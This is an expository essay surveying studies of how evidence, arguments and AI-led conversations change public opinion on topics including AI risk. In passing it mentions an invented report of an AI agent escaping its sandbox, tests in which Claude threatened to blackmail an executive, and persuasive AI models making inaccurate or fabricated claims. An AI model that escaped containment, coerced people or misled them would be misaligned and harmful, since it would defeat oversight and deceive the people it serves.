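All 1,862 participants, from a panel of American adults, read a brief neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 1,500 of them then gave their opinions. The other 350 or so first read two short paragraphs, in random order. One listed benefits, including food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other covered risks, on which it described the research as inconclusive. Some materials might harm people who breathed them in, and invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Participants rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly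 outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

Kahan and colleagues had also sorted participants by their values. Individualists want people to look after themselves without interference, whereas communitarians want society to secure everyone's basic needs. Hierarchs favour fixed differences of rank and role, and egalitarians oppose them. Each participant belonged to one group from each pair. The researchers predicted that individualists and hierarchs would play down the risks, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business or a challenge to people in authority. They expected egalitarians and communitarians, who tend to be more suspicious of industry, to do the opposite.

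| Group | Average without the text | Average with the text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Both hierarch and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

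The first row shows no overall effect, but the other rows suggest that the text moved people in opposite directions and that the movements cancelled out. The groups hardly differed among people who hadn't read the text, so readers weren't defending positions their side had already taken. Two paragraphs that didn't mention politics were apparently enough for people to work out which view suited their values.

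The division was small, however. Individualists and communitarians moved apart by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and every group reported still leaned towards the benefits. There were only 350 readers, and many subgroups had fewer than a hundred. Even on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they count only differences in the predicted direction, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians met only a lenient standard of significance. The gap between Republicans and Democrats also widened, but not by enough to rule out chance.

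The gap between white and black participants grew by 0.39 points, more than any gap between the cultural groups. Kahan and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, because race correlates with cultural values. It could also have other causes, such as different experiences of being told that something is safe.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a later experiment in which researchers kept the information balanced but varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists more favourable to nanotechnology and egalitarians and communitarians less favourable, while emphasising pollution monitoring did the reverse. When the researchers emphasised uses against frightening hazards, such as biological weapons or arsenic in groundwater, people tended to think nanotechnology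 itself was riskier, apparently because their anxiety about the hazard spread to the technology meant to address it.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

If balanced information can divide people, evidence against their views might even strengthen those views, which psychologists call a backfire or backlash effect. In the best-known demonstration, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found backfire effects when they corrected false claims about Iraq's weapons. If this happened often, people who explain AI risk to sceptics would be harming their own cause.

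Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for the effect in three large experiments. They first asked participants for their views, then randomly varied the evidence each person saw, and analysed supporters and opponents separately. The participant numbers below include small corrections from their later *Errata*.

The first experiment tested views on gun control in a representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. Graphs from an invented academic article barely changed people's policy preferences in either direction. But among people who had favoured stricter laws, evidence against gun control cut support for them by seven or eight percentage points.

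In the second study, 1,169 people recruited online watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with watching one video from each side, watching two in favour of an increase raised the wage that people thought right by $1.40 among existing supporters and about $0.60 among opponents. Watching two against an increase lowered it by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents.

The third experiment reused the 1979 materials on the death penalty, with 686 participants and many more combinations of evidence. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two reports that executions reduce crime ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two reports that executions increase it. Their attitudes to the death penalty moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. An opponent can accept that executions deter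 crime and still think them wrong, just as someone can accept a higher probability of AI catastrophe and still oppose a pause in development.

Of the 24 estimated effects across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. In the two experiments with a follow-up, the effects lasted at least ten days, though they weakened. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a few people whose original views hardened. Their participants also read or watched the material without anyone arguing with them. In a heated argument, people may come to distrust whatever the other side says.

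Corrections of false statements produce similar results. Guess and Coppock report that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the Nyhan and Reifler experiment on different issues and found a backfire in one. *Confronting Core Issues* describes the later published work, which covered more than 50 political claims, as robust evidence that corrections make beliefs more accurate. But Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a second study found the same. Still, backfires are rare, so the fear of causing one is a weak reason to withhold good evidence from a sceptic.

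This conflicts with Kahan's result less than it first appears to. Guess and Coppock were mostly measuring responses to evidence for one side, and people's views moved towards that side. Kahan's text gave evidence for both sides, so readers could give more weight to whichever paragraph they found more convincing. There is a hint of the same thing in the minimum-wage experiment, where opinions were more spread out among people who saw one particular pair of opposing videos than among people who saw neutral videos about the requirements of state minimum-wage laws. Guess and Coppock point out that this needn't mean anyone moved the wrong way, because opinions also spread out when some people respond more strongly than others.

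A fair reading of both findings is that people usually respond to evidence, but their values and loyalties affect how much weight they give it. The findings would conflict if Kahan's showed that values make people immune to evidence, but his experiment didn't test that.

### The same evidence with different weights

Ruth, the teacher in the invented exchange about off switches, finds the case Owen asked for. An AI company reports that one of its agents broke out of its sandbox while sorting invoices. She shows the report to Owen and another student, Mina, who had both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%.

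Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Mina and Owen both start at a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Mina thinks such a report is three times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds become 3 to 19, or about 13.6%. Owen thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, so his odds become 1.1 to 19, or about 5.5%.

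Owen might get to 1.1 without disagreeing with Mina about AI. Suppose both think that an honest company would have a 60% chance of publishing such a report if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't. Mina believes the company is honest. Owen thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that it is, and that otherwise it would publish a scary story whether or not the danger was real, to push up its share price. He would then expect to see the report 92% of the time if the danger is real (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100%) and 84% of the time if it isn't (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 100%). Dividing 92 by 84 gives about 1.1.

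Both of them have reasoned correctly, but they trust the company to different degrees. More detail about how the agent got out would barely change Owen's view, but confirmation from an investigator he trusts might change it a lot. Campaigners cite expert agreement for a similar reason, since a listener who distrusts one company may not distrust hundreds of scientists.

More evidence can widen the gap. After five such reports, Mina would be at 93% and Owen at 8%, although each report had moved both in the same direction. This assumes the reports are independent, which five reports from one company would not be. A third person might become less worried. If she thinks a dangerous world would have produced far worse incidents by now, she could judge such a mild one more likely in a safe world, and a likelihood ratio of 0.8 would lower her estimate from 5% to 4%. Guess and Coppock note that even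 backlash is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, so opposite reactions to the same evidence don't prove that anyone is being irrational.

How far people's estimates move also depends on where they start. Someone who begins at 0.1% and trusts the report as much as Mina does will only reach 0.3%. A survey that measures change in percentage points would record almost no change for this person and a large one for Mina, even though both gave the evidence the same weight.

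Not every kind of distrust is reasonable, though. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues' *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* describes an experiment in which some 1,600 American adults read arguments about nanotechnology from invented policy experts. According to Kahan and Rejeski's summary, participants tended to adopt the position of whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever that position was. Shared values are poor evidence that an expert understands nanotechnology. When participants saw experts who shared their values on both sides, those with different values tended to converge in their views.

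Owen could test his distrust by imagining that the same company had said its agents never break out. If he would have believed that, he distrusts the message rather than the company.

### How far this carries over to AI

The finding that people shift their views in the direction of the evidence they are shown is probably the one that applies best to AI. Guess and Coppock found this on three very different subjects, for arguments on both sides, and there is no apparent reason AI would be an exception. Field's small reading experiment and the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this, though Field's experiment was inconclusive and the petitions were about political causes rather than new technologies.

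Kahan's experiment is a less certain guide to opinions about AI. Most of his participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so the two paragraphs they read made up much of what they knew. By late 2026 many people use AI every day and have read years of news about it, so a short text adds less to what they know. Their opinions could be harder to change, or they could already have divided according to their values.

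It is also unclear which values AI risk would appeal to. Under Kahan's theory, we would expect individualists to dismiss it, because it justifies restricting companies, and egalitarians to take it seriously. But some of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies. An egalitarian who distrusts big business therefore has reason both to believe that its products are dangerous and to treat the warnings as marketing, as Lennard does. Individualists might see a threat to free enterprise, or they might worry that a few firms could end up controlling everyone else.

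The AI debate differs most from the GM food debate in its evidence. People who argue about GM food can consult decades of research on what happens to those who eat it. The AI debate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so even two people who trust the same sources can reasonably disagree about how much more likely a given incident is in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it is safe. Owen and Mina agreed on those probabilities, 60% and 20%, but most sceptics and campaigners have never compared their estimates.

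## Does reading an argument change people's minds?

Reading evidence about gun control or the minimum wage shifts people's views slightly on average. Arguments about AI risk probably sometimes do too, but few people have tested this. In one fairly informal attempt in 2024, AI Impacts showed its arguments to members of the American public, mainly to see whether they would find the same arguments weak as its own writers did.

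AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first gave their p(doom), defined as the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or leave people "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again. Ten of the texts were real arguments for AI risk. The eleventh was a control with the same introduction, which told participants to expect an argument that AI might threaten humanity, followed only by an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

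In the main round, 65% of people gave the same p(doom) afterwards, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. With 500 people, that is about 100 who raised it and 75 who lowered it. If the texts had no effect and people had changed their answers at random, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. The real arguments produced an average rise of 1.3%, which seems to mean percentage points. The average p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%.

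The music text ranked third for being compelling and third from last for raising p(doom), where it still beat two real arguments. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A more charitable explanation is that the music text is a decent argument that AI will matter to music, and participants were rating the argument rather than the danger. Either way, a high rating is weak evidence that a text changed anyone's estimate in the intended direction, since one participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

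The ranking of the individual arguments is weak evidence, since each text had only about 45 readers if AI Impacts divided them evenly. Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand ranked highest. One of these, as AI Impacts summarises it elsewhere, is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent, which are closer to the usual case for AI risk, ranked lower.

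The argument from expert opinion came last, although campaigners use it often. A reader of the poll pointed out a likely reason. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while the median participant's estimate was 11%. The argument may therefore have persuaded participants who trusted the experts to lower their estimates, which its writers hadn't intended.

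### When readers also see the objections

In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 7 raised their p(doom), 21 lowered it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the second and fourth rounds, AI Impacts left out the counterarguments, and p(doom) rose overall.

Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 only about once in 80 tries, so the counterarguments probably did have an effect. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people in the same round to see the counterarguments or not. The counterarguments also always came last. Another reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists, but AI Impacts didn't test that.

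A teacher who honestly sets out the case for worrying about AI and then the main objections may leave a class less worried than it was at the start, so campaigners will be tempted to leave the objections out. Whether the drop in worry is a bad result depends on how good the objections are, which a poll can't measure.

### The answer box matters too

Some participants in the poll typed their p(doom) into a text box, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Even before reading any arguments, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates than the others. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, suggested that buttons marked "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and AI Impacts agrees.

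The format also affected how often people seemed to change their minds. Someone who sets a slider to 6%, reads a text and tries to give the same answer again may land on 8%, which counts as a rise even though their view hasn't changed. With buttons, someone whose estimate rises from 6% to 20% may click "5–25%" both times, which counts as no change. Consistent with this, slider users moved more in both directions. But button users moved about as often as people typing a number, even though they needed a bigger change of mind to reach another button.

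With answer buttons that show ranges, the pollster also has to choose a number to represent each range. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, so a click on "5–25%" counted as about 11%, rather than the 15% given by the ordinary midpoint. Such choices matter when the whole effect is 1.3 points, and comparing p(doom) figures from two surveys that collected them differently is risky.

### Articles, videos and a packet of warnings

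A study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, found a much larger effect. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in which American and Dutch adults read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. The material included a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking's warning and a 500-word explainer from the news site Vox. According to *Paper Summary* (2023), the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

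That rise of 6.8 points is about five times what AI Impacts found, but the study had no comparison group, and demand effects may account for some of it. Georgiadis also counted any rise as an effect and classed both falls and unchanged answers as "no effect". Under that rule, the AI Impacts poll would show an effect for the 20% who went up, even though another 15% went down. The average of 6.8 points doesn't have this problem because it includes the falls.

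Participants also listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis recorded an effect if AI moved up a person's list or appeared on it for the first time. This happened for 40% of people on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. A reply beneath *Paper Summary* says that more than 90% of people hadn't mentioned AI, robots or anything similar when given this question. The gain may largely reflect what was on people's minds, since AI comes to mind easily after a video about AI and extinction. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but they also had different speakers and content, so the medium may not be the reason.

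In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) at New York University and Boston University tested longer readings. They recruited Americans with no computer science degree and no course in AI, and gave 100 of them a "Doomsday" packet. Its seven or eight pages were unedited excerpts from three published texts, which were the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report of tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The analysis included the 97 readers who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Another 718 people passed the same test on one of four neutral packets about language models or recommendation systems.

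The table gives average answers on five-point scales.

| Topic | Before the risk packet | After | Change | Change with the neutral packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Hou and colleagues measured the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing, both very strong evidence. Readers' views on whether AI will replace human workers stayed the same, so they hadn't turned against AI on every question.

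For loss of control the Bayes factor was 0.68, which Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive. People who read several pages about dangerous AI agreed slightly less afterwards that humans might lose control of it, probably because the questions had changed. The statements they rated before reading were fairly mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were much stronger, including that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the gap between them and the neutral readers is too large to put down to chance. Hou and colleagues didn't report that comparison, and part of the gap could come from the neutral packets making AI seem harmless. Even so, the inconclusive result doesn't show that the warnings had no effect on fears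 about losing control.

The change in views of AI's effect on society is easier to interpret, because that question stayed the same. It was a tenth of the scale's width, after more than half an hour's work for most people. The study doesn't show which of the three texts caused the change or whether it lasted. Participants also did not have to give a p(doom).

The experiment's main purpose was to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks" or "decides", affects readers' views. Critics often complain that this wording misleads the public. Hou and colleagues wrote each neutral packet in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording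 on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the last. Explainers probably needn't worry much that an occasional "wants" or "knows" will immediately change a reader's views. But the test used neutral explanations, and human-like wording could matter more in a warning about machines with goals, or after years of exposure to it in headlines.

### Readers who know the field

People who build AI systems may want a different kind of introduction from other readers. Vael Gates, whose interviews supplied the objections in Field's survey, ran a small pilot on this with Collin Burns in 2022. They picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. The participants scored each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

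The participants preferred technical pieces by their fellow machine-learning researchers. A short series of posts by a machine-learning researcher ranked first, and Gates's own talk about researchers' opinions ranked second. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Carlsmith, both popular with people who already worry about AI, ranked near the bottom. In their comments, participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and some wanted more empirical evidence.

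Gates and Burns asked what readers thought of the texts but didn't measure whether their views of existential risk had changed, so the results don't show that technical texts persuade technical people. Some of the favourites were milder about that risk, so sceptics may have liked them because there was less in them to disagree with. Every participant got the material in the same suggested order, which could also have affected the scores. And there was much less evidence to offer in 2022; the blackmail tests in Hou's packet, for example, date from 2025.

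The pilot is more useful as a guide to what will put such readers off. A machine-learning researcher who stops reading early because the text seems like philosophy won't reach the arguments that come later.

### What is left after a month

None of these AI studies followed readers for more than one session, so the best evidence on lasting effects comes from other topics. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five real opinion articles or nothing. The articles argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax and private health insurance for military veterans. The main experiment had 3,571 participants from an online work platform, and a second had 2,181 people whom the researchers called elites, including journalists, congressional staff and bankers. These numbers include the corrections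 in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which don't change the conclusions.

Two to four minutes of reading had a large effect by the standards of this research. Each article moved the online participants by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. If half of the people who read nothing agreed with an author, about 70% of that author's readers did, or about 62% among elites. Democrats moved towards the libertarian position too, but less than Republicans. An article hardly affected opinions on the other articles' subjects, as one would expect if readers had taken in its argument.

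Ten days later about half of the effect had gone, but it declined little more by day 30. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article makes some considerations more prominent in the reader's mind, an effect that fades, and also supplies information, which stays. If the same is true of AI texts, the Observatory's 6.8 points would have shrunk to about 3.4 within ten days and then stayed there. That is a guess, and it assumes that the 6.8 points were real.

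The article with the smallest effect on online participants questioned alarm about climate change, and its readers saw climate change as less of a crisis afterwards. Reading a well-written article for a few minutes can evidently make people worry less about a risk, and an article arguing that AI risk is overblown would work just as well.

Coppock and colleagues think their estimates are probably an upper limit on the effect in ordinary life, where people skip articles that look boring or disagreeable. They calculate that if 0.2% of American adults read an article and a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion shifts by 0.02 percentage points. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants, employed two of the three researchers and supplied the writers of four of the articles, but it had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

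### An argument that changed what students bought

A philosophical argument is closer to the case for AI risk than a newspaper column is, because the reader has to follow several steps to an unwelcome conclusion. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested one on students at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the students read James Rachels's ten-page argument against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes in a small class, and could also watch a short campaign video. The others did the same with an argument by Peter Singer, one of the researchers, that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Schwitzgebel expected the lesson on meat to change opinions but not purchases, while his two colleagues expected it to change both.

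About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus food receipts, available for 495 students, suggest that Schwitzgebel was wrong about purchases. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the lesson on meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. The researchers also sent out $10 restaurant vouchers, but in both groups, only 10% of the students who used one bought a meal without meat.

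Students who had read and discussed the argument about charity were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had studied the argument about meat. The researchers say the charity argument may have backfired, but also suggest that these students may have better understood how much they would have to give up. A reading and a class discussion shifted opinion towards the argument on meat but not on charity, at the same university and in the same week of the same courses.

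Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the lesson with 730 students and showed the video to only half of them. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the video made no detectable difference to opinions. Every teacher of the meat classes in the original study was vegetarian, but many in this one weren't, and opinions shifted even among students whose teacher said they weren't vegetarian. Meat's share of larger purchases fell again, from 51% to 42%, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 students.

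Changes in behaviour may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study by Jalil and colleagues at another college, in which a lesson on the climate and health effects of meat cut the share of meals with meat from about 58% to 54%. By the end of the academic year, the share had returned to roughly its original level.

In both Riverside studies, every student in the meat lesson had a class discussion as well as reading Rachels's article, so we can't tell how much the article would have achieved alone. The subject also helped. Philosophers who write about factory farming mostly agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, many students were probably undecided, and anyone who was convinced could act on it at their next meal. Someone convinced by an argument about AI risk has no such obvious next step.

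### The original argument or a summary?

None of the studies above gave some people an original AI-risk text and others a summary of it, so they can't show which is more persuasive. People who find a long text convincing often urge sceptics to read the original, arguing that summaries leave out what makes it convincing.

Comparing different studies can't settle whether full texts persuade people more than summaries do. AI Impacts used brief numbered summaries and found a rise of 1.3 points, while Georgiadis used articles and videos and found a rise of 6.8, but one of her articles was itself a 500-word summary and she asked participants a different question. Hou and colleagues used pages of original text but had no short version to compare them with. Gates and Burns deliberately chose short material, so their participants got 37 minutes of a talk by Carlsmith instead of his full report.

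The original may have more effect than a summary, which can state that a capable system will resist being switched off but has little room to explain why. If Coppock and colleagues are right that information outlasts the immediate effect of a text, the explanation may be the part that still matters a month later. But a longer argument also gives a doubtful reader more claims to reject, and many people won't finish it.

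That last problem could easily spoil a comparison. Suppose Ruth gives 100 students a long report and another 100 a two-page summary. Twenty finish the report, and their p(doom) rises by an average of 10 points. Ninety read the summary, and theirs rises by an average of 3 points. The rest of each group don't open what they were given, and their p(doom) stays the same. The report looks more persuasive if Ruth asks only those who finished, but if she counts everyone, the average rise is 2.7 points for the summary and 2 for the report. Self-selection is a problem here too, since the 20 who finished the report were probably the most interested to begin with.

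To compare the texts fairly, researchers would need to assign them at random, count everyone who received one, and question those people again after a month. They should also ask people to explain the argument in their own words, since a summary might raise p(doom) as much as the full report but leave readers unable to say why. The results would probably depend on what each reader doubts. A reader who can't see why a machine would want anything might find the answer only in the full report, after 39 pages of replies to other people's objections.

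## Is a conversation more persuasive than a text?

Conversation is more persuasive than text in most experiments that compare the two, as one would expect, since a conversation can address the listener's own objection.

The best controlled comparisons use AI systems as the persuader, and nearly all are about subjects other than AI risk, such as conspiracy theories and British politics. Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on dialogue about AI risk. Researchers like AI persuaders because a model can hold thousands of conversations under the same instructions, and they can change one instruction at a time to see how it affects persuasion.

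### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists regarded conspiracy theorists as almost immune to evidence, on the grounds that their beliefs met some emotional or social need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely met evidence that dealt with their own reasons. They tested this on 2,190 American believers, in two main experiments that worked in nearly the same way:

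1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, along with the evidence for it.
2. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed the description into a short statement. The participant rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers dropped anyone who gave less than 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned the participant to discuss either the theory or a neutral topic with the AI. For the theory, they gave the AI the participant's reasons and rating and told it to argue against the belief.
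4. The participant and the AI exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
5. The participant rated the same statement again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% of its starting rating among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, who had a neutral chat. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. On the 100-point scale, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. Belief among participants in the first experiment had not detectably recovered after ten days or after two months.

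The conversation lowered belief even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about 6 points. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

### What did the work?

The AI might have succeeded because it had good evidence, because people trusted a machine to be neutral, or because it was patient and polite. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* (2026) by repeating the experiment with 1,290 believers and changing one feature at a time.

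| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Made the AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on the harm that conspiracy theories do. Facts and reasoning therefore seem to account for most of the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so it could have missed smaller influences. The warning may matter more in other settings, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that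 disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes the chatbot less persuasive.

In a second experiment with 903 believers, belief fell by 14.6 points among those who had the full conversation with the AI, by 11.8 among those who got a single message from it, and by 1.4 among those who chatted about something unrelated. After subtracting the 1.4-point drop from both, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The plausible range is 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth could have contributed a good deal or nothing.

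Unlike a newspaper column, the single message was still a reply to reasons the person had just typed. If the result carries over to AI risk, asking a sceptic for their reasons and then writing one careful email could have most of the benefit of a long discussion.

### How much does a conversation add?

The largest comparison of conversation with ordinary text is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after an AI tried to persuade them in a conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Others read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI instead.

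A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9.0 points, compared with 6.1 for a message it wrote. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 10.5 and 6.9. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although their published point figures give 48% for GPT-4o. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. This is slightly less than in Coppock and colleagues' study of newspaper articles, where half the effect remained, so the effects of conversation don't obviously last longer than those of reading.

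*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reported two experiments on conspiracy theories that were only days old. One, with 472 participants, followed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. The other, with 1,042, followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers randomly assigned believers to discuss their theory with an AI, read a list of the known facts, or chat with an AI about something else.

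The table puts these comparisons together. Each figure is how many more points, out of 100, people moved in the intended direction than a control group did.

| Subject | The text | Effect of the text | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British politics (GPT-4o) | 200-word persuasive message | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| British politics (GPT-4.5) | 200-word persuasive message | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Conspiracy theories of all kinds | One reply to the person's own reasons | 10.3 | 13.1 |
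| Trump shooting | List of known facts | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Kirk shooting | List of known facts | 1.0 | 7.5 |

The rows involve different people, subjects and models, so the comparison is rough. But conversation's advantage was largest over a bare list of facts, which left readers to work out what the facts meant for their theory, and only about three points over a text that made an argument. The gap was also large in Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where the text was very weak. AI advisers persuaded people to change their answers to reasoning questions 42% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time with a static hint that named an answer and gave no reasons.

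Length may also explain part of the gap in the political experiments. The conversations took nine minutes, but people read 200 words in about one, and no one was given nine minutes of good prose to read instead. Some studies have found no gap. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments, each with about 800 Americans, in which a chatbot was no better overall than static text or paid human persuaders at reducing polarisation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar results, in which neither long conversations nor customised messages were more persuasive than a single basic argument.

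Very little was certain in the shooting experiments, which makes them more like AI risk in that respect than the other experiments were. Investigators knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. The AI argued less from facts than it did about older conspiracy theories, and spent more time on how much was still unknown, on open questions and on finding credible sources. It still lowered belief, but by about half as much as in the 2024 experiments.

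Pointing out how little anyone knows is a good way to make someone doubt a conspiracy, but it may not persuade sceptics of AI risk, who could take it as a reason to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations changed how people thought about later events. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had discussed their theory were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church attack in Michigan a few weeks later, although they were followed by slightly lower belief in conspiracies in general.

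### Information matters more than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied the AI's persuasion strategy. The AI moved people 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the best result of eight strategies. Two strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than the plain instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

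Personalising the AI's arguments with information about the listener, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age or their party, added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Even without this information, the AI could read what people typed and reply to it, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a single tailored message works well on conspiracy theorists. Anyone preparing to talk to sceptics about AI should probably spend more time learning the subject than profiling the audience.

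More information doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Telling the models to use a lot of information made some of them more persuasive but made the GPT model less so.

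Packing in information can also make an AI less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the AI's claims with an automated system, which they validated against professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims across all conversations as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under the other strategies but only 62% when the researchers told it to focus on information. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

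The errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. Someone who cuts false claims may therefore be almost as persuasive, provided they have true ones to replace them.

### Against champion debaters

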